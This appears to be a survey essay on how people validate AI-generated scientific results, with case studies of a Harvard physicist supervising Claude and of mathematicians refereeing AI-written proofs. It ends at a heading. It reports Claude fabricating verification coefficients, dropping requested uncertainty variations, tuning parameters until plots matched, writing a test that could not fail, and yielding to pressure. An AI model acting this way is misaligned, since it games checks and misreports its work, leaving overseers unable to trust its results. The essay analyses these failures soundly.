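# Modes of validating machine results and the human skills each requires

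## What it means to check a machine's result

Validation means deciding, from evidence gathered for the purpose, whether a result is correct enough to accept. Scientists have always validated one another's work, and they now also have to validate the output of AI systems, such as formulas, weather forecasts, recipes for new materials, statistical analyses and mathematical proofs. Many authors call this verification. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for testing a hypothesis against scientific knowledge, whether theory or data.

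AI systems now produce candidate results faster than people can check them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research tools up to June 2026, describes one system that wrote complete papers for roughly $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical preprints written by an internal model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a day later the company withdrew three of them, because a sign error in one had also damaged two related papers, and revised 14 more. Only about 300 of the results came with a version that a computer could check. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that researchers estimate people could need years to validate the whole set.

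Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, attributes the imbalance to a change in the effort required. Producing a plausible-looking paper used to take expertise, labour and time, which kept out a good deal of unreliable work. AI has removed much of that effort without making checking comparably easier. A paper also has to be written only once, while every reader who wants to check it must do the work again. Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, describes the same gap in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a July essay based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers. The essay contrasts abundant, easily produced conjectures with refutations that remain "physical and institutional" and therefore slow. The company has a commercial reason to praise its agents' ideas, but less of one to concede that laboratories cannot test them fast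 enough.

Apart from the volume of results to check, the person who has to accept or reject a result may be unable to produce one like it. Most scientists have no deep training in programming, according to Google DeepMind, but a scientist can now describe a data-cleaning script in ordinary language and have it within minutes. Someone who could not have written the script may also not notice that it deletes the wrong rows. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses "verification debt" to mean the checking that piles up when people use AI output in later claims before examining it, and warns that researchers may come to depend on output they cannot verify.

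### Correct, understood, important

Validation addresses only whether a result is correct. Whether anyone understands why it is true and whether it matters are separate questions, though the three are easily confused. A result can be correct without anyone understanding it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in November 2026 software confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that no human yet fully understands. Conversely, a reader can follow a clear argument and still miss a wrong sign in it.

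Understanding a result also differs from understanding the machine that produced it. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how a scientist arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which is the grounds for believing it. An idea that came from an accident or a dream can still be justified by rigorous work afterwards. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, arguing that people can accept a model's discovery without being able to interpret its internal activations, provided that the justification stands up.

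Ma treats novelty and significance as partly social judgements, and a reviewer who knows the field can often form a first view of both from the abstract. Checking validity takes more work, because the reviewer has to trace the reasoning through evidence, methods and assumptions. A result can be valid without being new. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers found that other people had already done some of the work in the OpenAI preprints.

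### Five modes of validation

There are five main ways, or modes, of checking a result.

Re-derivation means reaching the result again by one's own reasoning, along the same route or a different one. For instance, a physicist who gets a formula from a language model derives it again from the starting equations and compares the two. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, regard this as the default because a model's right and wrong answers sound equally confident. They see the effort it takes as the current limit on AI-assisted research.

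A consistency check tests a result against a condition it must satisfy if it is true, such as correct units, a known limiting case or a conservation law. For example, a formula for the speed of a falling stone must be wrong if it gives an answer in kilograms, and a checker can see this without an experiment.

An independent experiment checks a machine's claim against a new measurement. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist chose three. He then tested them on live human liver cells. Neither of Peltz's choices helped, but two of the agent's three blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. This account comes from Google DeepMind, which makes Co-Scientist, and a result in liver cells does not show whether the drugs would work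 in patients.

A statistical test checks whether chance, or a model fitting its data too closely, could explain the result. An analyst might build a forecasting model on one set of records and then score it on held-out data, which were not used to build it. Such tests matter more than they used to. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), the scale and complexity of modern AI models force researchers to assess statistical validity after training, whereas careful algorithm design once guaranteed it in advance.

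A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a program check every step. If an AI system writes a Lean proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, Lean's kernel, a small program, will accept it only if each step follows from the axioms and from results already established.

To validate results, physics often relies on mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments, biology on laboratory work, and medicine on clinical trials, as Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*. Formal proof is hard to use outside mathematics. Cornelio and colleagues observe that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to start from and that two of the best theories in physics, quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity, are inconsistent with each other.

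### Choosing, running and reading

Every check involves three jobs. Someone chooses the check and sets it up, a person or a machine runs it, and someone decides what the outcome means for the original claim.

| Mode | Choosing | Running | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | Pick a starting point and a route | Work through the steps | Decide whether the two results agree and, if they do not, which is at fault |
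| Consistency check | Pick a property the result must have | Calculate it | Decide whether a violation is fatal or a tolerable approximation |
| Independent experiment | Pick a measurement that would come out differently if the claim were false | Prepare the sample and measure it | Decide what the instrument has detected |
| Statistical test | Pick the data, the test and the threshold | Compute the score | Decide whether the score supports the claim as worded |
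| Formal proof | Write the claim and its assumptions in the proof language | Run the kernel | Decide whether the formal statement means what the original claim meant |

Tools can most easily take over the running of a check, because once somebody has set it up, the remaining steps follow rules or can be made to. Choosing a check and interpreting its outcome require knowledge from outside the set-up, such as what usually goes wrong with results of this kind and how people intend to use the answer.

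Medvedev and colleagues illustrate the point with a box of 50 balls. Somebody has drawn ten, all black, and wants the probability that the next is also black. A short answer in ordinary language can sound convincing without stating an assumption its figure depends on, that the drawn balls stay out of the box. Lean would certify a correct calculation whether it assumed the balls were put back or kept out, so a person has to say which rule describes the box.

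Medvedev and colleagues built a working system in which a language-model agent proposes a mathematical model, lists its assumptions and writes a proof in Lean. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and a human scientist approves or rejects the assumptions and the conclusion. They tried it with two agents on each of four tasks: the balls, the fish population of a lake, the best moment to salt heating water, and the cooling of a cup of coffee. The human had to read between 16 and 97 lines per proof, out of totals between 115 and 428. That is much less reading, but these were simple, everyday problems where a bad assumption is fairly easy to spot. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that researchers will need a solid knowledge of the world, to judge the assumptions a machine proposes, and fluency in Lean or a similar language.

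Statistics has a more familiar version of the same split. Software computes the test, and a well-designed test can reliably reject a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. But according to a commentary in The Transmitter, most people read the conclusion in words and never look at the exact hypothesis. Someone therefore still has to confirm that the analysis supports that conclusion.

### What a passed check is worth

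A check can fail by accepting a wrong result (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a right one (a false rejection). The early claims of arsenic-based life are a well-known false acceptance in biology. According to Cornelio and colleagues, they led to years of wasted effort before other scientists overturned them. False rejections attract less notice. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark for groups of AI models that criticise one another's scientific claims, found that this criticism sharply increased false rejections, because the models tended to return "uncertain" instead of a verdict.

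A check's blind spot is the set of errors it cannot catch, however carefully someone runs it. Checking units will never catch a formula that gives kinetic energy as *mv*² instead of ½*mv*², since both have units of energy. Formal proof has a blind spot too, because Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim written at the top of the file but not that this claim is the one people had in mind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained this limit.

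How much a pass should raise confidence in a claim depends partly on how often the check passes wrong claims. Suppose that 60% of an AI system's claims are right, and that a check passes 95% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 claims, 57 of the 60 right ones pass, along with 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so a claim that passes has a 57/65, or about 88%, chance of being right. If the check instead passed half of the wrong claims, 20 of them would get through and the probability would fall to 57/77, or about 74%, which is not very far above the 60% before the check.

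In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are right to begin with, *s* the share of right claims that pass and *f* the share of wrong claims that pass, then

P(right, given a pass) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The starting share *p* can matter more than the quality of the check. On a hard open problem, perhaps one candidate in twenty is right. If the better of the two checks above is applied to such candidates, only 20% of those that pass are right. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the reciprocal of the share of passes that are right, which is the number of passed candidates an expert must read for each right one. That number is about 1.1 when 60% of candidates are right at the start, and five when 5% are.

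Nie and colleagues tested AI checkers on mathematical problems with known answers, which they withheld from the checkers. They reasoned that right solutions to hard problems are rare and a false rejection may throw away a discovery, so they capped false rejections at 5% and measured how many wrong solutions each method rejected. On a set of competition problems, taking votes from repeated runs of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rejected 38% of the wrong solutions. The other 62% passed, compared with 50% in the invented example. A method that first searches for possible errors and then judges each one separately rejected 70%, and 90% after further training. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a checker's reach, so these figures should not be taken to represent the best checkers of late 2026. Still, *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that AI finds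 21% of the errors in scientific manuscripts, and at that rate an AI reviewer's failure to find errors is weak evidence that a manuscript has none.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose, as before, that a check passes 95% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones. If a second check has the same rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, a claim that passes both is right about 97% of the time. If both checks miss the same errors, the second adds almost nothing. Nie and colleagues saw something similar when they collected more and more votes from one model. The share of wrong solutions rejected rose for a while and then levelled off. The same reasoning supports the claim in *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) that agreement among AI models is not independent verification.

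A check can be worthless even when the claim it confirms is true. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams announced that he had confirmed the gravitational redshift, an effect that general relativity predicts. The effect is real, but his measurements and theoretical assumptions were both flawed. According to Cornelio and colleagues, critics cited the episode as evidence against Einstein for decades.

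### Who is able to check

Generative expertise is the ability to produce the kind of result being checked, not only to judge it. It is close to what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call contributory expertise, which, according to Physics World, scientists acquire during their apprenticeship as graduate students.

Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language and judgements without the ability to do its work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) trace the term to Collins's years among gravitational-wave physicists, when he found himself in technical arguments about their detectors although he was not a physicist.

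Whether a checker needs generative or interactional expertise affects how checkers should be trained. Google DeepMind warns that AI agents may de-skill young scientists before they develop the judgement to use the agents well, and suggests periods of training without them, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. If sound checking takes generative expertise, a field that hands its production work to machines will eventually run short of people able to check them. If interactional expertise is enough, at least for some modes or some of the three jobs, the loss is smaller and training could be quite different.

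Specific cases can settle more of this than general argument can. For each case, we can ask what the check established, which errors it could have missed, who or what chose it, ran it and read its outcome, and what any people involved had to know. The answers bear on the broader question of whether people can soundly check what they could not have produced.

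## Re-derivation: a physicist supervises Claude through a particle-physics calculation

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, directed Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. Schwartz (2026) describes the project in *Vibe physics*, an essay that Anthropic published in March. Anthropic has an interest in how its model is portrayed, but Schwartz spends much of the essay on what the model got wrong. He had picked a problem that he was confident he could solve himself, so he could re-derive anything he doubted, which most people who check a machine's work are less able to do.

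### What Schwartz wanted to calculate

An electron and a positron that collide at high energy can annihilate and produce quarks and gluons, which physicists call partons. Each parton turns into a narrow spray of particles, a jet. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the debris, from 0 if two jets fly apart back to back to 1 if particles leave evenly in all directions. The theory should predict how often each value occurs.

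Physicists calculate the prediction in successive orders, each more accurate and more laborious than the last. At the lowest order there are three partons, and C cannot exceed 3/4, its value when the three carry equal energy and leave at 120° to one another. The predicted rate is finite just below 3/4 and zero above it. At the next order a fourth parton can push C past 3/4, but the predicted rate grows without limit as C falls towards 3/4. Catani and Webber (1997), in *Infrared Safe but Infinite*, traced this infinity to stopping the calculation after a fixed number of orders, and named the feature a Sudakov shoulder.

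The trouble comes from terms containing ln *c*, where *c* = (8/3)(C − 3/4) measures the distance above the shoulder. Close to the shoulder the logarithm is very large, and every order brings higher powers of it. Resummation adds up the dominant terms from all orders, and the total is finite. Catani and Webber had resummed the largest terms, and Schwartz wanted to include the next largest. His method needs a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into a hard function for the production of the three partons, a jet function for each jet, and a soft function for low-energy gluons.

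### How the project ran

Schwartz first asked the leading models for the whole paper in a short prompt, and all of them failed. For the second attempt, he allowed himself only to type instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude handle files and run programs. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3.0. The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages, and Claude worked through it, keeping a file of results for each task.

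By the end of the third day Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The project took two weeks, 110 drafts, 36 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and more than 40 hours of computing. Schwartz needed hours to confirm one error in the central formula, and about a week to get the results right. He estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone and one to two years with a second-year graduate student. The tenfold speed-up he reports is an informed guess, because nobody did the calculation without Claude for comparison.

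Schwartz (2026) published the result in early January as *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*. In the paper, he credits Claude with every calculation and takes full responsibility for the content.

### Errors that an outsider could have caught

A physics graduate who programs well but has never done a calculation of this kind would still have caught some of the errors if they had supervised the project. Claude announced that it was ready for the second stage after 7 of the 14 tasks in the first, a mistake anyone could have caught by counting. Formulas in the draft sometimes differed from those in Claude's own task files, and Schwartz found this by having Claude compare the two file by file. Claude also got simple factors of 2 wrong when comparing the theory with a simulation, and a comparison plot shows such a mistake at once.

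The uncertainty band was a worse case because it looked right. The band shows how far the predicted curve moves when the physicist varies certain arbitrary energy scales. Schwartz had asked for the standard variations of the hard, jet and soft scales. Claude judged the hard variations too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother, and delivered the plot as finished. Schwartz called the plots "too good". An outsider would probably have admired them too, but could have found the omission by checking the plotting code against the instructions.

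Two further errors affected the checks themselves. Schwartz asked Claude to verify that its formulas, expanded order by order, gave the correct terms. It kept producing "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. When he objected, Claude conceded that it had constructed some of them to satisfy the condition being tested. Later, while writing code, Claude replaced a formula from the paper with a simpler pattern from other examples, in which the resummed result equals the unresummed one multiplied by a suppression factor. The two results should agree when the factor is 1, but this formula makes them agree whatever the physics, so the test could not fail. Finding this out took hours of debugging, although asking whether the test could fail would have exposed the problem and requires no particle physics.

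### Errors that needed a specialist

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, one of Claude's working files, summarises a 2022 paper that Schwartz co-wrote on the shoulders of two other event-shape measures, and the copied part may well have come from there. Those measures depend on a jet's total mass, whereas the C-parameter near its shoulder depends only on motion out of the plane of the three jets. If a jet of mass *m* splits in two, and the split makes an angle φ with that plane, it adds 12 sin²φ · *m*²/*Q*² to *c*, where *Q* is the collision energy. The usual jet function does not include this dependence on φ.

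Schwartz did not notice at first either, because the formula looked natural. Once he was sure it was wrong, he told Claude that it had mishandled the jets and had to derive a new jet function from first principles, which it did. An outsider could have checked every step after the formula and still accepted a wrong result.

A term containing ln 3 also looked wrong to Schwartz. When he pressed Claude about it, Claude said it had been masking the problem. He dug further and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters until the plots matched. Another mistake involved MS-bar, a convention physicists use to remove infinities, and certain constants with them, from intermediate steps. Claude, GPT and Gemini all mishandled the convention, which left a stray log(4π). Only someone who had applied the convention many times would expect that constant to be gone.

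Claude also did not know which checks to run. Schwartz had to name the standard ones, such as whether the prediction stays the same when an arbitrary scale changes, and each of them exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Once he named a check, Claude ran it in about five minutes, where a student new to it might have taken two weeks. Running a check had become quick, but choosing it and reading the result still required someone who had done such calculations before.

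### Grades of re-derivation

Re-deriving a result can mean anything from reading the argument carefully to starting again by a different method. This section distinguishes five grades, each with an example from the calculation.

Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper contains, and then he read through them all. Specialists check finished mathematical proofs in much the same way. Line-by-line reading exposes steps that the author asserted without deriving. It is poor at catching a wrong starting point that looks familiar, as the factorization formula did.

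One check is to recompute a single number. For three partons with energy fractions *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, C equals 6(1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)(1 − *x*₃)/(*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃). If they share the energy equally, each fraction is 2/3 and C is 6 × (1/27)/(8/27) = 3/4, as it should be. This takes a minute and confirms only one number, but it can reveal an error. Schwartz's January paper needs the product of two vectors that describe the jet directions. The main text gives 3 and an appendix gives 3/2. With the vectors as he defines them, the product is 1 − cos 120° = 3/2. The appendix does the actual calculation with the right value, so the slip appears to be harmless, but it went uncorrected through 110 drafts and the use of three AI models.

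**Solving a special case with a known answer.** One of Claude's unjustified assertions was that a low-energy gluon raises C in simple proportion to its energy, ω. For massless particles, C is 3/*Q*² times the sum, over all pairs of particles, of the product of their energies and the squared sine of the angle between them. If the three partons together give up the energy ω, their contribution to C falls by (3/2)ω/*Q*. Pairing the gluon with each parton adds ω/*Q* times the sum of the squared sines of the three angles between them. For a gluon in the plane of the jets, that sum is 3/2 in every direction, so C does not change. For a gluon at right angles to the plane, the sum is 3, and C rises by (3/2)ω/*Q*. The assertion was therefore wrong, because the change in C depends on the gluon's direction. The check needs only school trigonometry, but somebody had to suspect the assertion first. Schwartz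 did, and Claude corrected it after he told it to start from scratch.

A common variant in numerical work is to choose the answer first and construct a problem that has it. Fung (2026), in *A Reproducible Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks*, had an AI system write a set of standard physics solvers and their tests from a single prompt. For one equation, the test starts with a chosen solution, sin(π*x*) sin(π*y*), derives the problem it solves, and gives that problem to the program. The AI also wrote the verification report, which would be weak evidence if the correct answers were not in textbooks.

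Checking a result against a known answer can also miss errors, as the C-parameter calculation shows. Catani and Webber had already found how the next-to-leading-order prediction depends on ln *c*, and any new derivation has to reproduce their result. Schwartz's paper does. The ln *c* term depends on the jet contribution plus twice the soft one. If *a* stands for 6*C*_F + β₀ and *b* for (2*C*_F + *C*_A) ln 3, where *C*_F, *C*_A and β₀ are constants of the theory, the jets contribute −*a* − 4*b* and the soft function contributes 2*b*. The sum is therefore −*a*, because the ln 3 terms cancel. A calculation that left those terms out of both parts would match the known answer equally well. *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation*, in its flawed draft of 22 December (Schwartz, 2025), already claimed agreement with Catani and Webber.

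There are two ways to calculate the soft contribution. One is a direct integral over gluon directions. The other uses the fact that the full prediction must not depend on an arbitrary scale, which forces the hard contribution to equal the sum of the jet and soft contributions. In the January paper, the hard contribution is −*a* − 2*b*, and the jet and soft contributions add up to the same value, (−*a* − 4*b*) + 2*b*, so the two methods agree.

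Yet the December draft claimed the same kind of agreement for a different value. Its soft contribution was 12*C*_F + 2β₀, or 2*a*, which is about 31 for five types of quark, while the January value, 2*b*, is about 12.5. The draft also writes the balance with different signs, so a difference in conventions may explain part of the gap. It probably does not explain all of it, because β₀ depends on the number of quark types and the integral in the January paper does not. If so, the December agreement was a false acceptance. A second derivation is good evidence only if whoever does it does not know the expected answer or is not influenced by it.

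**Checking with independent numerics.** EVENT2, an old Fortran program, simulates collisions and computes the rate at next-to-leading order without using the factorization formula. The paper subtracts the predicted logarithmic terms from the simulated rate, separately for three parts of the calculation. The remainder levels off smoothly as *c* approaches zero, as it should if the terms are right, whereas a mistake in them would leave a remainder that kept growing.

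This was the strongest check in the project, but it has limits. EVENT2 stops at next-to-leading order, while the paper sums terms from all orders, so the higher-order terms rest on the derivation alone. EVENT2 is also built on the same theory, so its agreement with the formula doesn't show that the formula describes real collisions. Data near this shoulder are sparse, and a follow-up project to compare the prediction with experiment is under way. Finally, the numerics were independent of the formula, but the comparison was not independent of Claude, which ran the simulation, drew the comparison, and had made the plots match in December.

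### Why the same model's second opinion is weak evidence

After Claude had corrected a series of minor mistakes, Schwartz asked it to look for more, and it found none. The faked uncertainty band and the wrong factorization formula came later. Schwartz advises repeating the request until nothing new turns up, because the model tends to find one error and stop. That is sensible, but a final check that finds nothing shows only that the model has stopped finding errors.

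A model that re-derives its own result is likely to repeat its mistakes. It has the same habits, such as reverting to textbook conventions when a paper uses others, and it can usually see its earlier answer. Schwartz also found that if he pushed Claude hard enough on a point, it eventually gave him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not that answer was justified. So a re-derivation under pressure can confirm the supervisor's guess as easily as the model's earlier answer.

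Suppose the model that made the 100 claims in the earlier example, 60 of them right, checks them by working each problem again, and that it repeats its own mistakes four times in five (an invented figure). Then 32 of the 40 wrong claims pass, and a claim that passes has only a 64% chance of being right.

Schwartz found it more useful to have GPT and Gemini check Claude's written-out calculations before he read them. GPT solved the hardest integral, and each model caught some of the others' errors. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms, including the log(4π). Different models can also share errors for reasons specific to the models.

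Asking the same model to try again can help. Claude found the mistake in its treatment of soft gluons and derived the right jet function once Schwartz told it where to start afresh. But Schwartz had to be the one to doubt the results. He tried to make Claude question its own work with a standing instruction that forbade phrases such as "this becomes" or "for consistency" in place of a calculation, and required it to admit when it did not know. He reports that such instructions helped a little.

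### Other theoretical physics in 2026

Karthik Duraisamy, who blogs about AI in science, asked colleagues in physics about the paper and reports that they did not consider it a toy demonstration (Duraisamy, 2026). None of them claims to have confirmed the result by redoing the calculation. Schwartz says other physicists are using the paper, which may expose remaining errors in time.

Schwartz describes a comparable project from the same months. His Harvard colleague Andrew Strominger and others worked with OpenAI on a paper that included a difficult, well-defined calculation. As Schwartz understands it, an unreleased version of GPT did the calculation with little help. He was not part of the work and does not say how the group checked the result, so his account is better evidence that models can now do such calculations than that people can check them with little effort. In both projects,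 physicists chose the problem.

Fung's demonstration is easier to assess because it avoids new science. The largest error in the first six energy levels of a quantum oscillator was about 0.0003, and the errors shrank at the rate theory predicts as the grid became finer, which would be unlikely if the solver used a faulty formula. But these exercises have known answers, whereas in new research, such as the C-parameter calculation, only parts of the answer are known.

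By March 2026 Schwartz was using language models in all his research and typically running four or five projects at once, moving between windows to read output and send new instructions. He does not say how much of that output he re-derives. If each project needed a week of checking like the one in December, one physicist could not check five projects as fast as the models produced them.

People without the physicist's training now have the same tools. The physics blog 4gravitons, whose author had written on Anthropic's science blog about AI tackling a publishable physics problem, later ran a post titled "Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong". Readers of the earlier piece had begun sending him their own discoveries. The title is harsh, but it means that few such claims are right to begin with, and most of the senders can't do the stricter checking this requires.

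## Expert reading: mathematicians judge AI-written proofs

Mathematicians usually accept a new proof once specialists have read it line by line, as Schwartz read Claude's calculations. Schwartz could also compare the calculations with a simulation, which is rarely possible for a proof in pure mathematics. In 2026 mathematicians read AI-written proofs for a project called First Proof, where they already had a correct answer to every question, but when OpenAI announced ten new theorems in August, they had only OpenAI's proofs.

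### Questions with unpublished answers

In *First Proof* (2026), eleven mathematicians proposed testing AI systems on questions from their own research that they had solved but not yet put online. On 5 February they released ten such questions with encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to try them.

The organisers also tried the questions on AI models. The models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only the ninth and tenth were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The ninth was less impressive than it looked because a nearly identical proof already existed.

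OpenAI posted its own attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of them, including its proof for problem 2, had a high chance of being correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five, because the company had concluded after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. OpenAI had an interest in the proof being right, but it had also consulted experts before making the claim. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later credited Google and OpenAI with at least partly solving eight of the problems.

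In the second round the organisers controlled how the models were used and graded the answers, neither of which they had done in February. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they collected ten more questions, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. They dropped two candidates because AI models had traced them to results already in the literature. They then ran four systems with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, built by academic teams, were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and combine the output. One answer was missing because of a technical failure, which left 39 to grade.

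Thirty referees, three for each question, met at Harvard in June. The editors labeled each answer with an animal name to hide its origin and gave it to two or three referees, who rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. To choose between minor and major revisions, a referee had to decide whether they would trust a mathematician who knew the field to fix the flaw without anyone reading the fix.

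The editors rated five answers essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. So 17 of the 39 answers passed, covering seven of the ten questions. One of the five essentially flawless answers solved a problem about randomly driven equations by a new route and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution did.

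### What the referees caught

Some errors could be spotted with little knowledge of the field. One answer to a geometry question rested on two inequalities about a pair of four-dimensional boxes. Doubling every edge of both boxes multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every size. Another answer to the same question quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the question's author. That paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this, and anyone who looked up the paper could have too.

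Other errors were harder to see. One question was whether a randomly driven equation has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer cited a theorem as true at every point, as its argument required, but the theorem is true only at almost every point, meaning that exceptions can exist but have probability zero. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have found this error difficult to isolate.

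An answer about weighted coin tosses relied on a lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one, and attributed it to papers that do not contain it. A referee who knew the area saw that the lemma would also settle a version of Csoka's conjecture, which is still open, so a proof was very unlikely to be in print already. An answer about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence in geometry, presented a crucial claim as an established result, but the referees knew it was not in the literature. They thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and disagreed over whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions.

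The referees often found meticulous detail on routine steps and very little on the hardest ones, where an answer might just appeal to "standard arguments". This is awkward for a reader, because correct routine work encourages trust just before the steps that most need checking.

The third round, in October, involved five systems and proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. The best harness, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, compared with five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose parameters are public, solved none. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers, so even a correct proof could mislead readers about the source of its ideas.

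The organisers now also subtracted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to decline questions when unsure. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five questions and solved three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It was right on 60% of the questions it answered, compared with 70% for Astra, which answered all ten. The difference means little on so few questions, but the results give no sign that declining questions made Siege's remaining answers more trustworthy.

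First Proof's referees had advantages that most checkers lack. They could compare an answer with a human proof, and one of them seems to have written the question he was refereeing. Unlike in controlled tests of reviewers, nobody had planted errors in the answers, so we don't know how many errors the referees missed.

### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten open problems, including how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and how hard it is for computers to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points). According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote Lean versions. The company took responsibility for their correctness. Lean's kernel accepted the formal proofs,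 but someone still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the published ones. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed when SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the announcement a day later.

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined the reviews available by 27 August, including 18 reports on individual chapters, with at least one for each of the ten chapters. They found no surviving confirmed error in a principal result. They do not claim to have reconstructed the proofs, and they note that the 18 reports may not come from 18 different reviewers.

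One of the two auditors works at a Polish academy of information technology, and the other lists a chair of theoretical physics at a body called Naturally Intelligent Systems, which also published the project's assessment form. They organised the review project and wrote part of the record they were auditing, and they say they are not independent of it. They also used generative AI in preparing the article. Their audit is useful as a catalogue of what reviewers checked, but it is weaker evidence than a journal's referee reports would be.

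The clearest mistake in the record is Sienicki and Sienicki's own. Chapter 6 concerns games in which two players share quantum particles but cannot talk to each other, and the chance that they win every round when many are played at once. The proof includes a condition on the average chance of losing one of the remaining rounds, which the manuscript marks with a bar over the symbol for winning. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition became one about winning. Sienicki and Sienicki reported an error. Their objection was correct for the altered formula but was a false rejection of the actual proof, and they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

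The reservation about Chapter 8 is more serious. The chapter concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which is about the largest convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. In the plane, the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) is such a shape, and its area, 4.5, is the maximum. OpenAI claims to have the answer for every dimension. Two reviewers found no error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones. The stricter reviewer thought several limiting arguments were too compressed to check fully. Sienicki and Sienicki classed the chapter as not fully verified rather than averaging the two opinions.

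### Four verdicts on a doubtful step

Sienicki and Sienicki use four verdicts to distinguish such cases. Suppose a proof contains the unexplained line "2ⁿ is greater than *n*² for every whole number *n*". A reader who tries *n* = 3 finds that 2³ is 8 and 3² is 9, so the verdict is **confirmed error**. In a real case from First Proof, the referees built a counterexample to a false lemma about weighted coin tosses.

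Now suppose the line reads "for every *n* from 5 upwards", which is true. A reader who works out the missing argument has found an **expository omission**, a step that the writer should have shown but that any competent reader can recover. A calculation described as "direct" in Chapter 10 of OpenAI's manuscript is an example. A reader who tries to justify the line and can neither prove nor refute it has found an **unresolved gap**, like the supposed fact about matroids. If the reader lets the line pass because it looks right, the verdict is **verification incomplete**. One report on Chapter 1 recalculated a central constant, about 0.6044, and got the same value, but did not rederive all the estimates behind the theorem.

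"No confirmed error" is compatible with any of the last three verdicts, so it is a weaker statement than "every step checked". To see roughly how much weaker, suppose again that 60% of claims are right and that each wrong proof has one wrong step. A reader who checks a random 60% of the steps and never misjudges one will pass 40% of the wrong proofs, so a proof that passes has a 79% chance of being right. If the reader instead checks every step but overlooks one error in ten, that chance is 94%.

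When readers skip steps, they skip the long estimates and the appeals to specialised theorems. First Proof's referees found many of the gaps in such steps, and a second reader may well skip the same steps as the first.

### When later theorems support an earlier one

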